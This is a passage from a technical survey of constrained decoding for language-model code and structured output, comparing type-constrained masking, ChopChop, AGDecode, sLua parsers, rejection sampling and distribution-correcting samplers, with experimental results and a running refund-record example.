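Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. They compared type constraints with an idealized syntax constraint, which they assumed would repair every program with a syntax error. The table totals the results of all six models for writing programs from scratch.

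| Exercises | Programs | Compilation errors without constraints | With ideal syntax constraint | With type constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |

Averaged over the models, type constraints removed 75.3% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP, while the syntax constraint removed 9.0% and 4.9%. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average, because a program that compiles can still compute the wrong result. When the task was to repair programs that had failed to compile, the number that passed rose by 37%.

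Checking the whole vocabulary at every step took more than five minutes on every exercise, so the decoder instead samples a token, checks it, and samples again only if the check fails. For one small model, the first token passed in 99.4% of cases. The median time per program increased by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

### What a strict test can cost

Mündler and colleagues' prototype does not support all of TypeScript, so they kept every program that compiled when generated without constraints and regenerated only the others with the type constraint. These results depend on that procedure, because it meant the constraint could not break a program that was already correct.

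*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* tested the same tool on the same six models, but applied the constraint to every program. Unconstrained decoding solved more exercises than constrained decoding in all 24 combinations of model, exercise collection and temperature, and 22 of the differences were statistically significant. On HumanEval at temperature 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the exercises without constraints and 72.3% with them. Even the share of programs that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%.

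Most of these failures were unfinished programs. Apart from timeouts, only 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid. One cause of unfinished programs is that the tool does not support references to functions defined later in the file, although TypeScript allows them. If the model starts to call a helper function it has not yet defined, the test blocks the name. The model then has to continue with low-probability tokens, and it often runs out of time or tokens before finishing the program.

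Further experiments in the paper suggest that the problem comes from the strictness of the test, not from using constraints. With a complete test for syntax, constrained decoding outperformed unconstrained decoding by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When the test was incomplete, performance fell by up to 97%. Fine-tuning the model on programs that satisfy the constraint reduced timeouts by 53% to 73%.

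A programmer who has only a strict test should therefore first let the model write freely and apply the constraint only if the result does not compile.

### ChopChop: the set of programs a prefix can become

Nagy and colleagues chose a lenient test for TypeScript instead. Their framework, ChopChop, analyses the set of syntax trees that the prefix can still become. If the output must be a sum of odd integers with an even total, and the prefix is "1+2", the analysis takes the following steps.

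First, the program splits the prefix into numbers and plus signs. The last number is still open, so the 2 may be complete or may be the beginning of a longer number. Together with the grammar, this gives a set S with three parts:

```
S  =  1 + 2
   or 1 + 2[0-9]+
   or S + [0-9]+
```

The second line covers all sums in which more digits follow the 2. The third line covers all longer sums by adding another number to any member of S. S refers to itself, so the computer can store it as a small graph with a cycle.

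The programmer's functions, called pruners, then remove the invalid trees. The first pruner keeps only odd numbers. It goes through the definition line by line and restricts each number to those that end in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9:

```
T  =  nothing
   or 1 + 2[0-9]*[13579]
   or T + [0-9]*[13579]
```

The first line is now empty because 2 is even. When the pruner reaches S again inside the third line, it detects that it is already processing this set and inserts a reference to T, since it would otherwise never finish.

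The second pruner keeps sums with an even total. A sum of two parts is even if both parts are even or both are odd, so the pruner splits each line into these two cases. It keeps the whole second line, where both numbers are odd.

Finally, the program tests whether the remaining set is empty. It starts by assuming that every set defined in terms of itself is empty and revises this assumption until nothing changes. Here the second line contains, for example, 1 + 21, so the set is not empty and the decoder accepts the prefix.

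In the prefix "1+2+", the 2 is complete, so every possible sum contains an even number. The first pruner leaves only a set T of the form "T = nothing, or T + an odd number". If T is assumed to be empty, this definition adds nothing to it, so T stays empty and the decoder rejects the second plus sign.

A programmer could also write a pruner for the strict refund predicate.

The TypeScript pruner works like a type checker, except that it receives a set of programs instead of one. If x is an integer, the position requires an integer, and the set contains `x + 6` and `false`, the pruner keeps only `x + 6`. Function calls are harder because an unknown function could have infinitely many argument types. The pruner leaves the arguments unrestricted until the function is known. In practice this loses little precision, because the model writes programs from left to right and the function's name comes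 before its arguments.

In the second application, refactoring, the model has to rewrite an arithmetic expression without changing its value, for instance by naming its parts. ChopChop applies a list of algebraic rules to the original expression and stores the resulting equivalent expressions in a compact graph. The decoder then allows only programs in this graph, and for these rules the prefix test is exact.

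### Results for ChopChop

Nagy and colleagues tested three models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures between 0.01 and 1.0. They used 10 refactoring tasks and the 72 of 809 MBPP exercises that they could solve in their subset of TypeScript. Each run had a limit of 150 seconds. A TypeScript run succeeded if the program compiled, whether or not it solved the exercise. Each model could have at most 360 successful TypeScript runs, one for each exercise at each temperature.

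| Decoder | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Tool of Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

Enforcing only the grammar was worse than enforcing nothing. The grammar describes a small subset of TypeScript, so it blocked many programs that would have compiled. Some models then imitated features the grammar left out. One model wrote `newArray(...)`, a call to a function that does not exist, because the grammar did not allow `new Array`.

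ChopChop uses the same grammar but blocks such calls. It still produced fewer compiling programs than Mündler and colleagues' tool, which supports more of the language. The gap was widest at temperature 1.0, where models often used unsupported features despite being instructed to avoid them.

In refactoring, the differences were larger. Without constraints, none of the three models produced a correct answer in 50 runs, whereas with ChopChop they produced 33, 43 and 42. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the unconstrained models, because they often added explanations, which counted as errors. When the prompt asked the models to mark off the code, they gave 0, 13 and 13 correct answers without constraints and 45, 41 and 38 with ChopChop.

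The grammar did not prevent these explanations. It accepts a series of words as nested function calls, so CodeLlama 7B could write an English sentence that began "Here is an equivalent refactored version". The equivalence constraint rejects this sentence because its words are not variables in the original expression.

Checking added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, task and temperature. CodeLlama 13B takes 81 milliseconds to generate a token on the same hardware, and checking TypeScript added another 107 to 173 milliseconds, which more than doubled the generation time. Nagy and colleagues describe the overhead as small. The implementation is not optimized, and a fast syntax filter could remove many tokens before the slower analysis.

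### Completable prefixes that the model cannot complete

A prefix test establishes that a valid continuation exists, but not that the model is likely to find it. Nagy and colleagues show this with a program that CodeLlama 7B wrote when only the grammar constrained it:

```
const divisors: number = x / 25;
...
while (divisors > 1) {
    ...
    divisors = divisors - 1;
```

The keyword const means the value can never change, so the last line is an error. The mistake is in the first line, where the model should have written "let". ChopChop would accept the first line, because many valid programs begin with it, and block only the assignment inside the loop.

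By then, the model is committed to a loop that counts down. The decoder removes only the rejected token and samples again, so it never returns to the word `const`. In the best case, the model adds useless but valid text such as spaces or comments. In the worst case, it writes more and more deeply nested arithmetic, which makes the set of possible programs so large that the analysis runs out of time.

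Mündler and colleagues' tool has the same weakness. In one exercise, CodeLlama 34B tried to call the member sort on a number, which has no such member. The decoder steered it to toString, and the model then kept adding string operations. Every prefix could be completed, but the model never finished the program. Most of the remaining compilation errors in their experiments had similar causes.

The prefix test is already correct, so solving this problem would require the decoder to backtrack further or the model to learn the rules. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) takes the second approach with a system called TyFlow. Its model generates a sequence of decisions, rather than program text, that corresponds step by step to a proof that the program is well typed. The paper reports that this eliminates type errors and improves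 functional correctness. However, the model has to learn this representation, so a programmer cannot simply add the method to an existing model.

### AGDecode: queries about the values in a program

A program can be well typed and still divide by zero. *AGDecode*, from October 2026, enforces conditions on the values that a program computes. It deals with code in C such as:

```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
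```

The function malloc reserves memory and returns a null pointer if it fails. Writing to a null pointer is an error, and so is the division if num is 0. Later code cannot repair either error, so the decoder has to block the write and the division unless earlier code has excluded these cases, for instance by returning if x is null.

The system describes the rules of the language as an attribute grammar. An attribute grammar attaches information to each part of the syntax tree, such as the type of an expression or the variables in scope, and defines how to compute it from neighbouring parts. Parts the model has not yet written become holes. The decoder translates the tree and its holes into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether the holes can be filled without breaking a rule.

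*AGDecode* illustrates this with a small language that can add numbers but not strings. Suppose the model has written `str foo =`, which declares a string variable. The hole after the equals sign could become a string, an integer, a decimal number, a variable or a sum. The solver accepts the prefix if it finds at least one choice that yields a string. After the model writes `"bar"`, the only such choice is a string constant, so the prefix passes. If the model then added a plus sign, no choice would remain, because a sum that begins with a string is invalid.

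For C, the formulas also record which conditions hold on each path through the program. The rule for a division a ÷ b requires b ≠ 0, much as giving the divisor the refinement type {v : int | v ≠ 0} would. In one test, the model began a function with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null. The decoder later allowed the model to write `arr[` to read from the array, but it would have blocked the bracket without the assertion.

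Expressions and statements can contain others of the same kind, so the formulas must be recursive. They are constrained Horn clauses, rules that derive one relation from others and from conditions on numbers. Solvers exist for these clauses, but none can decide every case.

### When the solver returns "unknown"

A solver query may also end without an answer, for instance because it exceeds a time limit. In this case, *AGDecode* rejects the token in one mode and accepts it in another.

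Conservative mode, which rejects the token, has the same risks as any other strict test.

In speculative mode, the decoder accepts the token and continues. Each later query covers the whole prefix, so a single positive result also confirms all earlier unverified tokens. If the result is negative, any of these tokens may have caused it. The decoder would then have to go back and find out which one, but the prototype cannot do this.

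The evaluation used speculative mode with a limit of five seconds per query. CodeLlama 13B wrote C functions for 77 exercises at three temperatures. Over all three, the queries ended as follows:

| Result | Queries | Share | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid completion | 5,051 | 43% | 1 to 2 milliseconds |
| A valid completion exists | 3,996 | 34% | 1.1 to 2.0 seconds |
| No result within the limit | 2,757 | 23% | 5 seconds |

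The decoder can therefore reject a bad token almost immediately, but confirming a good one usually takes more than a second. Confirming every token would be too slow for everyday use.

The time a check takes depends less on the program's length than on which parts are unfinished. After `arr[i`, the index could be i, i + 1, a variable whose name begins with i, or infinitely many other expressions. Most timeouts occurred at unfinished expressions like this. Once the statement is complete, the index is known to be i and the query is easy. *AGDecode* therefore suggests checking at the end of each statement and backtracking if the check fails.

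The evaluation does not include the number of functions the model finished or how many of those were safe. The decoder accepted about 6,750 tokens in 231 runs. If it sent one query for each token, the average output had only about 29 tokens, so many functions probably remained incomplete. One known cause is the C notation `*arr`, which reads the value at a pointer. If the decoder blocks `arr` after the model has written the asterisk, a safe pointer has to follow instead, and often there is none. `arr[` causes fewer problems, because the model can still turn `arr` into a test such as `arr == NULL`. The system also has no model of the computer's memory, so it cannot guarantee memory safety in general.

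How a programmer should treat "unknown" depends on the final check. For a refund record, the final check is a small addition that always gives a result, so the decoder can safely accept tokens for which the solver returns "unknown". For a C program, the final check is another solver query, which may also return "unknown". The calling program must then treat that result as a failure, because nobody has shown that the code satisfies the predicate.

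### Restricting the language instead

Netflix has used a different approach to guarantee that generated code runs without errors. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025), a model writes scripts that give new abilities to characters in a computer game. The game runs the scripts immediately, so no programmer can correct them first.

Their decoder uses a "tree of parsers". Each parser handles one kind of construct, such as an expression that yields a string, and has a small grammar with empty slots. When the decoder creates a parser, it fills the slots with the variables and functions that exist at that point and have a suitable type. The tree has one branch for each way the text could continue, and the decoder removes a branch as soon as the model writes something that does not fit it. Zhang and colleagues, who also fill grammar slots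 during generation, describe this as the mechanism closest to their own.

The scripts are written in sLua, a version of the programming language Lua that Li and colleagues simplified for this purpose. Every variable has a declared type. The language has no null pointers, recursion or data structures that can grow, and it limits the number of loop iterations. Scripts affect the game through at least 55 functions, which Li and colleagues designed so that no script can call them in a harmful way. They prove that every script the decoder completes will terminate and run without errors.

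The method needs no solver, because the language can express almost none of the errors that a solver would have to exclude. The limit on loops avoids the halting problem, just as a step limit does for the record that contains a program. However, programmers can use the method only where such a simple language is sufficient.

Li and colleagues ran eight tasks ten times each with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. Each task required up to eight scripts that work together. Their method had the highest success rate of those they compared, and it failed only when the model repeated itself until it reached the 1,500-token limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, produced slightly more highest-quality results (38 versus 33) without constraints but with a chance to correct its errors. However, it also graded the results, so it may have favoured its own scripts.

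Constrained generation ran at 7.64 tokens per second, compared with 18.89 without constraints. Building a token automaton for each new piece of grammar, as engines do for fixed formats, would have reduced the speed to about 2 tokens per second or less. Sampling a token first and then checking it was faster, as in the work of Mündler and colleagues.

### How close these systems come to refinement types

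The function `net`, which deducts a $15 handling fee, illustrates the differences. Its argument x lies between 40 and 250, and its result must lie between 1 and 250. Suppose a model writing the function body completes the statement `return x - 300;`, which always gives a negative amount.

Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript tool, the tree of parsers for sLua, and ChopChop's TypeScript pruner would all accept this statement because the result is a number. They enforce the base type but not the predicate.

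The ChopChop framework is more general. Equivalence to a given expression is a demanding predicate, and ChopChop enforces it exactly for its list of rules. It is less suited to restricting the ranges of computed values. *AGDecode* argues that ChopChop would need a separate symbol for every combination of values, making the set of programs too large to store, but does not test this claim experimentally.

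*AGDecode* comes closest among existing systems to enforcing refinement types during decoding. Its formulas include arithmetic and the conditions on each path, so a programmer could in principle require the result to lie between 1 and 250. The solver would then have to prove nearly the same formula as a refinement type checker, but for a program that still has holes. So far, the system has enforced only three conditions: no access through null pointers, no division by zero and no use of uninitialized variables.

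These difficulties arise mainly because the missing part of a program can be any expression of any length. A record has a fixed shape, so if the shop splits a refund between the customer's card and a voucher, the only unknowns are two integers. The solver always returns a result for the sums and comparisons involved. A solver is therefore more likely to be practical for records than for programs, although none of these experiments tested it on records.

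The results for code may also not generalize to current models. These constrained-decoding experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, mostly with 2 to 34 billion parameters, and tested them on short, self-contained functions. Larger models make fewer errors that a type constraint could prevent. Within the Gemma 2 family, the 2-billion-parameter model produced 103 HumanEval programs that did not compile, while the 27-billion-parameter model produced 15. Mündler and colleagues expect more benefit in languages with stricter rules or less training data. They cite tests in which even the strong models of early 2025 failed to produce code that compiled in 18% to 39% of difficult Rust tasks and in 40% to 60% of tasks in OCaml and Haskell.

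A programmer who uses a hosted model cannot try this alone. The decoder needs the probabilities of all next tokens, which commercial APIs do not provide in full, so the provider would have to run the type checker or solver on its own servers.

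## Masking compared with checking the finished value and retrying

A program can also enforce a predicate without a mask by letting the model write a complete record, running the final check, and starting again from the same prompt if the check fails. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The program only has to decide P on a finished value, so the method also covers predicates without an exact prefix test, such as the requirement that a record's program halt within n steps. It also works with hosted models, because the calling program doesn't need token probabilities.

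### What retrying returns and what it costs

Suppose that every attempt satisfies P with the validity probability p, independently of the others. To return y on attempt k, the program must fail k − 1 times and then draw y, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · Pr(y). Summing over all k gives

Pr(y) · (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = Pr(y) / p

Retrying until a value satisfies the predicate samples from the model's distribution conditioned on the predicate, so valid values keep their relative probabilities. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p. A program that gives up after n attempts fails with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, but any value it does return still follows the conditional distribution.

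The attempts are independent only if each one uses fresh random draws. At temperature zero, the model writes the same invalid record every time, and a cache that returns the stored response to a repeated prompt has the same effect.

For some predicates, the expected number of attempts, 1/p, is far too large for retrying to be practical. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write test files for the database engine SQLite. Only 2 of 500 files matched the required grammar, so each valid file would take about 250 attempts on average.

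Testing the prefix while the model is writing can reduce the waste, because the program abandons an attempt as soon as the test fails. It then starts again from the beginning, whereas a masking decoder would draw another token at the same place. If the test never rejects a prefix that could still become a valid value, every valid attempt runs to its end, so the distribution stays exact.

### One refund, two distributions

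In this example, which uses invented figures, the record gives the refund first and the items second, and the refund must equal the sum of the items' prices. The model begins the amount with 2 in 90% of cases and with 4 in 10%. After the 2, it writes 00 with probability 0.98, and 10 or 50 with probability 0.01 each. After the 4, it always writes 0. If the amount is a possible total, the model then lists matching items. No combination of items costs 200 dollars, so of these amounts only 40, 210 and 250 are valid.

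| Refund | One unconstrained attempt | Retrying, if it succeeds | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (invalid) | 88.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 10% | 84.7% | 10% |
| 210 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 45% |
| 250 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 45% |

Without masking, the probability that an attempt produces a valid refund is 0.1 + 0.009 + 0.009 = 0.118. Retrying takes 8.5 attempts on average, and the probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.882¹⁰, or 28.5%. Masking always returns a valid refund in one attempt.

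The two methods differ because a mask depends only on whether a valid continuation exists. Both 2 and 4 can lead to a valid value, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged, even though the model would have finished validly in only 2% of cases after the 2 and in all cases after the 4. After the 2, the mask blocks 00 and rescales the remaining probability from 0.02 to 1, which makes 210 and 250 fifty times as likely as before.

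The conditional distribution is not necessarily the more accurate one. If the customer returned only item A, the correct refund is 40 dollars, and retrying returns it far more often than masking does. But if the customer is owed a refund for B and C and the model has added 90 and 120 wrongly, the correct refund is 210, which masking returns in 45% of cases and retrying in 7.6%. Retrying preserves the model's proportions among valid values, which can be a poor guide to the correct value when the model put most of its probability on an invalid one.

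In both cases the low p is a warning that something has gone wrong. The shop sees a series of failures if it retries, but with a mask it sees nothing unless the decoder keeps a record. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) points out that the combined probability of the allowed tokens, which a masking decoder computes anyway, shows when generation has reached such a point. A shop that runs its own decoder could multiply these probabilities during generation and send a record to an employee if the product is too small. Here the product is 1 for a refund of 40 and 0.02 for the other two.

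### Correcting the mask

To sample the conditional distribution one token at a time, the decoder would have to weight each token t after a prefix s by the chance that it ends well:

p*(t | s) is proportional to Pr(t | s) · c(s + t)

Here c(s + t) is the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from s + t, produces a valid value. In the example, the 2 gets 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and the 4 gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After rescaling, the 4 has the correct probability, 0.847. An ordinary mask replaces c with 1 wherever c is greater than zero.

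Computing c exactly means summing over every possible continuation, which is rarely feasible. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which estimates c from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, assumes that c is 1 for every prefix it has not yet explored and lowers the estimate when it finds invalid continuations. In the refund example, ASAp finds the correct value after visiting the 2 once. Real grammars have far more prefixes, and ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the conditional distribution than the output of ordinary masking.

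Later methods have different guarantees about what they return in limited time. The table applies them to the refund example with a budget of ten attempts, steps or parallel drafts.

| Method | Returns a refund | Share of 40 among refunds | Promise in limited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | always | 10% | A valid value with a fixed distortion |
| Independent retries | 71.5% | 84.7% | The exact distribution, or no value |
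| Markov chain sampling | always | 63% | A valid value; each step reduces the distortion |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | always | 57% | A valid value if the mask guarantees one; more drafts reduce the distortion |
| Constrained adaptive rejection | always | 84.7% | The exact distribution, or no value |

Markov chain sampling, the method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, starts with a record generated under a mask and revises it repeatedly. Each step cuts the record at a random point, generates a new ending under the mask, and accepts or discards the result. In the simplest version, every step generates a whole new record. Let q(y) be the probability that masking produces y. The program replaces the current record y with the new record y′ with probability

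min(1, [Pr(y′) / q(y′)] / [Pr(y) / q(y)])

The ratio Pr/q is 1 for a refund of 40 and 0.009/0.45 = 0.02 for the other amounts, so the program always accepts a change from 210 to 40 but accepts the reverse only 2% of the time. The share of 40 rises from 10% to 63% after ten steps and to 83% after thirty.

The aim of the SQLite experiment was to find software errors by running many varied test files. Files from ten-step Markov chains reached up to 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masking and 29.9% for ASAp. However, the version of the chain closest to the conditional distribution did not reach the most branches of the three, so even here matching that distribution was useful only as far as it improved testing.

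Sequential Monte Carlo develops several drafts, called particles, in parallel. After each token, the program multiplies a draft's weight by the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed. It then copies drafts with high weights and drops those with low weights. In the refund example, a draft that begins with 2 ends up with a weight of 0.02, and one that begins with 4 keeps a weight of 1. The 57% in the table is for a program that weights ten drafts once, at the end, and picks one. It falls short of 84.7% mainly because, in 35% of cases, none of the ten drafts begins with a 4. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes such estimates as consistent but biased, meaning that they approach the correct distribution as the number of drafts grows, but any finite number leaves an error.

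The weights normally require a check of every token in the vocabulary, which is slow for a predicate that only a type checker or an arbitrary program can evaluate. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this. Their sampler draws a token, checks it, and removes it from the draw if it is invalid. Once it has found a valid token, it continues until it finds another, and estimates the allowed probability as

(1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first success) / (total rejections + 1)

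After the 2, the sampler usually draws 00 first, which gives an estimate of (1 − 0.98)/2 = 0.01. In the remaining 2% of cases, the estimate is 0.5 or 1. The average is exactly 0.02, which is enough for the drafts to converge on the correct distribution.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, estimate c itself. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. A program can then calculate how likely a prefix is to reach a valid end within the token limit under the simpler model. In a test on JSON function calls with 16 drafts, their method reached 71.6% accuracy, compared with 69.7% for sequential Monte Carlo with ordinary masks. The ordinary masks also did not account for the 128-token limit, and only 95.4% of their outputs satisfied the constraint, compared with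 100% for the new method.

For database queries, the number of drafts mattered more than the estimate of c. With ordinary masks, going from one draft to eight raised accuracy from 59.8% to 67.2%. Compared with ordinary masks, the hidden Markov model raised accuracy by 1.9 points with eight drafts but lowered it by 3.6 points with one. It also slowed generation by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on its size, while ordinary masks slowed it by only 8%.

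*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exactness of independent retries but uses each attempt to improve the next. The program records every invalid next token along the path the model took, removes those branches from the distribution, and samples the next attempt from what remains. If the model writes 200, the program removes that branch, and the next attempt must succeed because this example has no other invalid amount. In general, the chance of success never falls from one attempt to the next. The prefix test does not have to be exact, because the program can skip recording at any position where testing is too difficult.

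In software-testing tasks, this method lowered the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. A simpler version that records only the outputs that failed could still have a rejection rate above 99% after 1,000 samples. Even at 95%, a program needs 20 attempts on average to get one valid value. The method is useful when a program needs many outputs for the same prompt, but a shop with a new prompt for every complaint starts each time with an empty record.

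In *The Parser Already Knows* (August 2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, do the learning before generation, training a small model to predict c from the parser's state and the candidate token. They illustrate the need for this with strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. If the language model assigns all strings equal probability, 00000 should have probability 1/17, because there are 17 valid strings, but masking returns it half the time.

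A correction by logistic regression came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did on 12 of 14 small grammars for logical formulas. It took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It did worse than masking on one of four database queries. The mask still guarantees valid syntax, but extra computing time does not remove errors in the correction. Such errors are likely for refunds, because whether a valid amount will follow a 2 depends on the customer's complaint, while the parser is in the same state after a 2 whatever the complaint says.

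### When a constraint makes the output worse

In the refund example, the prefix test is exact. A strict test can do more harm, as the TypeScript tool's poor results showed. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* explains these results by comparing three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those the language permits, and those the constraint permits. Among the programs the model is likely to write, a constraint helps when it removes ones the language forbids and does harm when it removes ones the language permits.

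The tool's checker rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs that compiled when Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints. In one exercise, a model was writing a call to isPalindrome, a function it would define further down. The checker blocked the name after "is", so the model completed it as isNaN, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong results.

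The paper measures the effect of strictness alone by removing individual features from a complete grammar for TOML, a simple configuration file format. The table gives the share of 100 tasks in which the model's file matched the reference exactly, averaged over ten runs.

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
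| Complete grammar without comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| Complete grammar without a space before "=" | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The space before the equals sign is optional and has no meaning, so forbidding it excludes no content. Yet when the space was forbidden, the largest model almost never produced the right file, and it ran out of time in 86.5% of cases. Much as in the refund example, a valid continuation without the space always exists, but the model gives it very little probability. Forbidding comments caused no such problem.

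Fine-tuning the model to comply with the constraint reduces the gap between constrained and unconstrained performance but doesn't eliminate it. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 32B solved 77.6% of the HumanEval exercises with the TypeScript constraint and 82.0% without it.

Where no exact test exists, the paper recommends a strict test over a lenient one, because only a strict test guarantees valid output. This reason no longer applies if the program also checks the finished value.

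### Whether format constraints reduce reasoning accuracy

Several studies have found that models solve fewer problems when they must answer in JSON. The prompt and the mask could both be responsible. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated their effects by testing the same prompts with and without a mask. They used six open models with up to 32 billion parameters, four formats, and problems in mathematics, science and logic. The instruction to use a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

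Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average from the instruction. With JSON masks, their accuracy stayed the same or improved in almost every test. But when a mask forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of calculating.

The newest study, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026), finds no harm from masks that only enforce a format or rule out invalid answers. It proves that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the constraint permits that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. This follows from the completeness result for sampling, that masking never makes a valid output less likely. In the refund example, 40 keeps its 10% probability and the other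 valid amounts become more likely. But the theorem compares masking with a single unconstrained attempt. Masking can do much worse than retrying, which raises the probability of 40 to 84.7% in the same example.

This is compatible with the 1.6 points that Lee and colleagues measured. In their experiments, the mask also applied while the model was reasoning inside a JSON field, so it could change the reasoning itself. When Nguyen and colleagues used a mask to force models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step", it generally helped, but it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5 4B on competition mathematics by 6.6%. Lee and colleagues also tried to recover the answer from output that did not match the format, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted such output as wrong, so every format error prevented counts in a mask's favor.

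Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, from constraints on the content of the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four words, and the mask allowed only four-letter answers. Such a constraint turns some invalid answers into correct ones and others into valid but wrong ones. Invalid and wrong answers both score zero in a benchmark, so the mask can only help there. In a payment program, however, an invalid refund leads to a retry or a call to an employee, while a valid but wrong refund costs money. *The Constraint Tax* also identifies wrong answers that fit the schema as the main concern with small models.

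When a format reduces accuracy, the remedy is to let the model reason freely and constrain only the final answer. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in plain text, then used a second call to convert the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden draft before writing the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

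*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that needs only one call. The model writes without a mask until it produces a trigger, such as the end token. The decoder then switches the mask on for the final record. All outputs had a valid format, and the method used 5 to 20 extra tokens. A refund assistant could write that B costs 90 and C costs 120 before it starts the record. If the addition is right, the model is also more likely to write 210 without the mask, so reasoning first can raise p as well as accuracy.

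### Retries that include the error

Many programs don't repeat the original prompt after a failure but add the error message to it. Kizito (2026), in *Turn*, builds this into a programming language for agents. The expression `infer Refund { prompt }` calls a model and returns a value of the declared type Refund:

1. The compiler turns the type into a JSON schema.
2. At run time, the model receives the prompt and the schema.
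3. The runtime system checks the response against the schema.
4. If the check fails, the system prompts the model again and includes the validation error, up to three times by default.
5. If every retry fails, the program receives an error that it can catch.

Kizito proves that every field has its declared type if the expression completes without an error, which is again partial correctness. The predicate is weak because the schema distinguishes numbers, strings, truth values and lists but contains no ranges. A refund of 300 would pass, so the programmer has to add the range check separately.

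Error messages change the distribution because the next attempt starts from a different prompt. Suppose the model writes 200, receives a list of the seven possible totals, and then writes 210 with probability 0.6, 250 with 0.3 and 40 with 0.1. After at most one retry, the program returns 210 in 54% of cases, 250 in 27% and 40 in 19%. Independent retries would have returned 40 in 85% of cases. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ for the probability of failure also no longer holds, because each attempt's chance of success depends on the earlier outputs.

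For a single refund, returning the validation error message to the model before it retries often helps, since the model can then correct its addition. It also makes retries useful at temperature zero, because the message changes the prompt. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* uses such a loop, with defaults of temperature zero and three retries.

How much a retry helps depends on what the feedback tells the model about the error. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), the success rate with raw error output stayed flat between four and eight calls. With feedback that stated where the error was, what the checker found and what it expected, a Llama model's success rate kept rising up to six calls. Plain prose with the same information worked nearly as well as named JSON fields.

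Feedback cannot correct errors the check does not detect, and it can introduce such errors. If the message gives only the 250-dollar limit on the refund, the model may simply write 250. The message should repeat the reason for the refund as well as the limit, and direct the model back to the items in the complaint.

### Choosing a method

If any valid value is acceptable, the choice can be based on computing time. Retrying takes about 1/p generations, where p is the probability that an unconstrained generation is valid. Masking takes one generation that is slower by some factor, so retrying is faster if p is greater than 1 divided by that factor, ignoring the time taken by the final check. For the automaton masks that Dang and colleagues measured, the factor is 1.08, so masking is faster unless p is above about 0.93. For ChopChop's TypeScript analysis with CodeLlama 13B, the factor is between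 2.3 and 3.1, so retrying is faster once p exceeds 0.32 to 0.43. In that experiment, 72% of the unconstrained programs compiled, but the model nearly always failed on some exercises, so p has to be measured on the task at hand, with a bound on the measurement error.

Masking has a greater advantage over retrying when the final check is slow, because retrying runs the check 1/p times on average, where p is the probability that a value passes. If the check is a long test run or a person's review, the decoder should enforce every part of the predicate that an automaton can handle, which raises p for the remaining parts.

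If the frequencies of the outputs matter, independent retries are the simplest exact method as long as the expected number of attempts, 1/p, is practical. When it is too large, constrained adaptive rejection sampling suits programs that draw many outputs from one prompt. Markov chains and sequential Monte Carlo suit programs that need a value on every call and can accept some remaining distortion in the frequencies.

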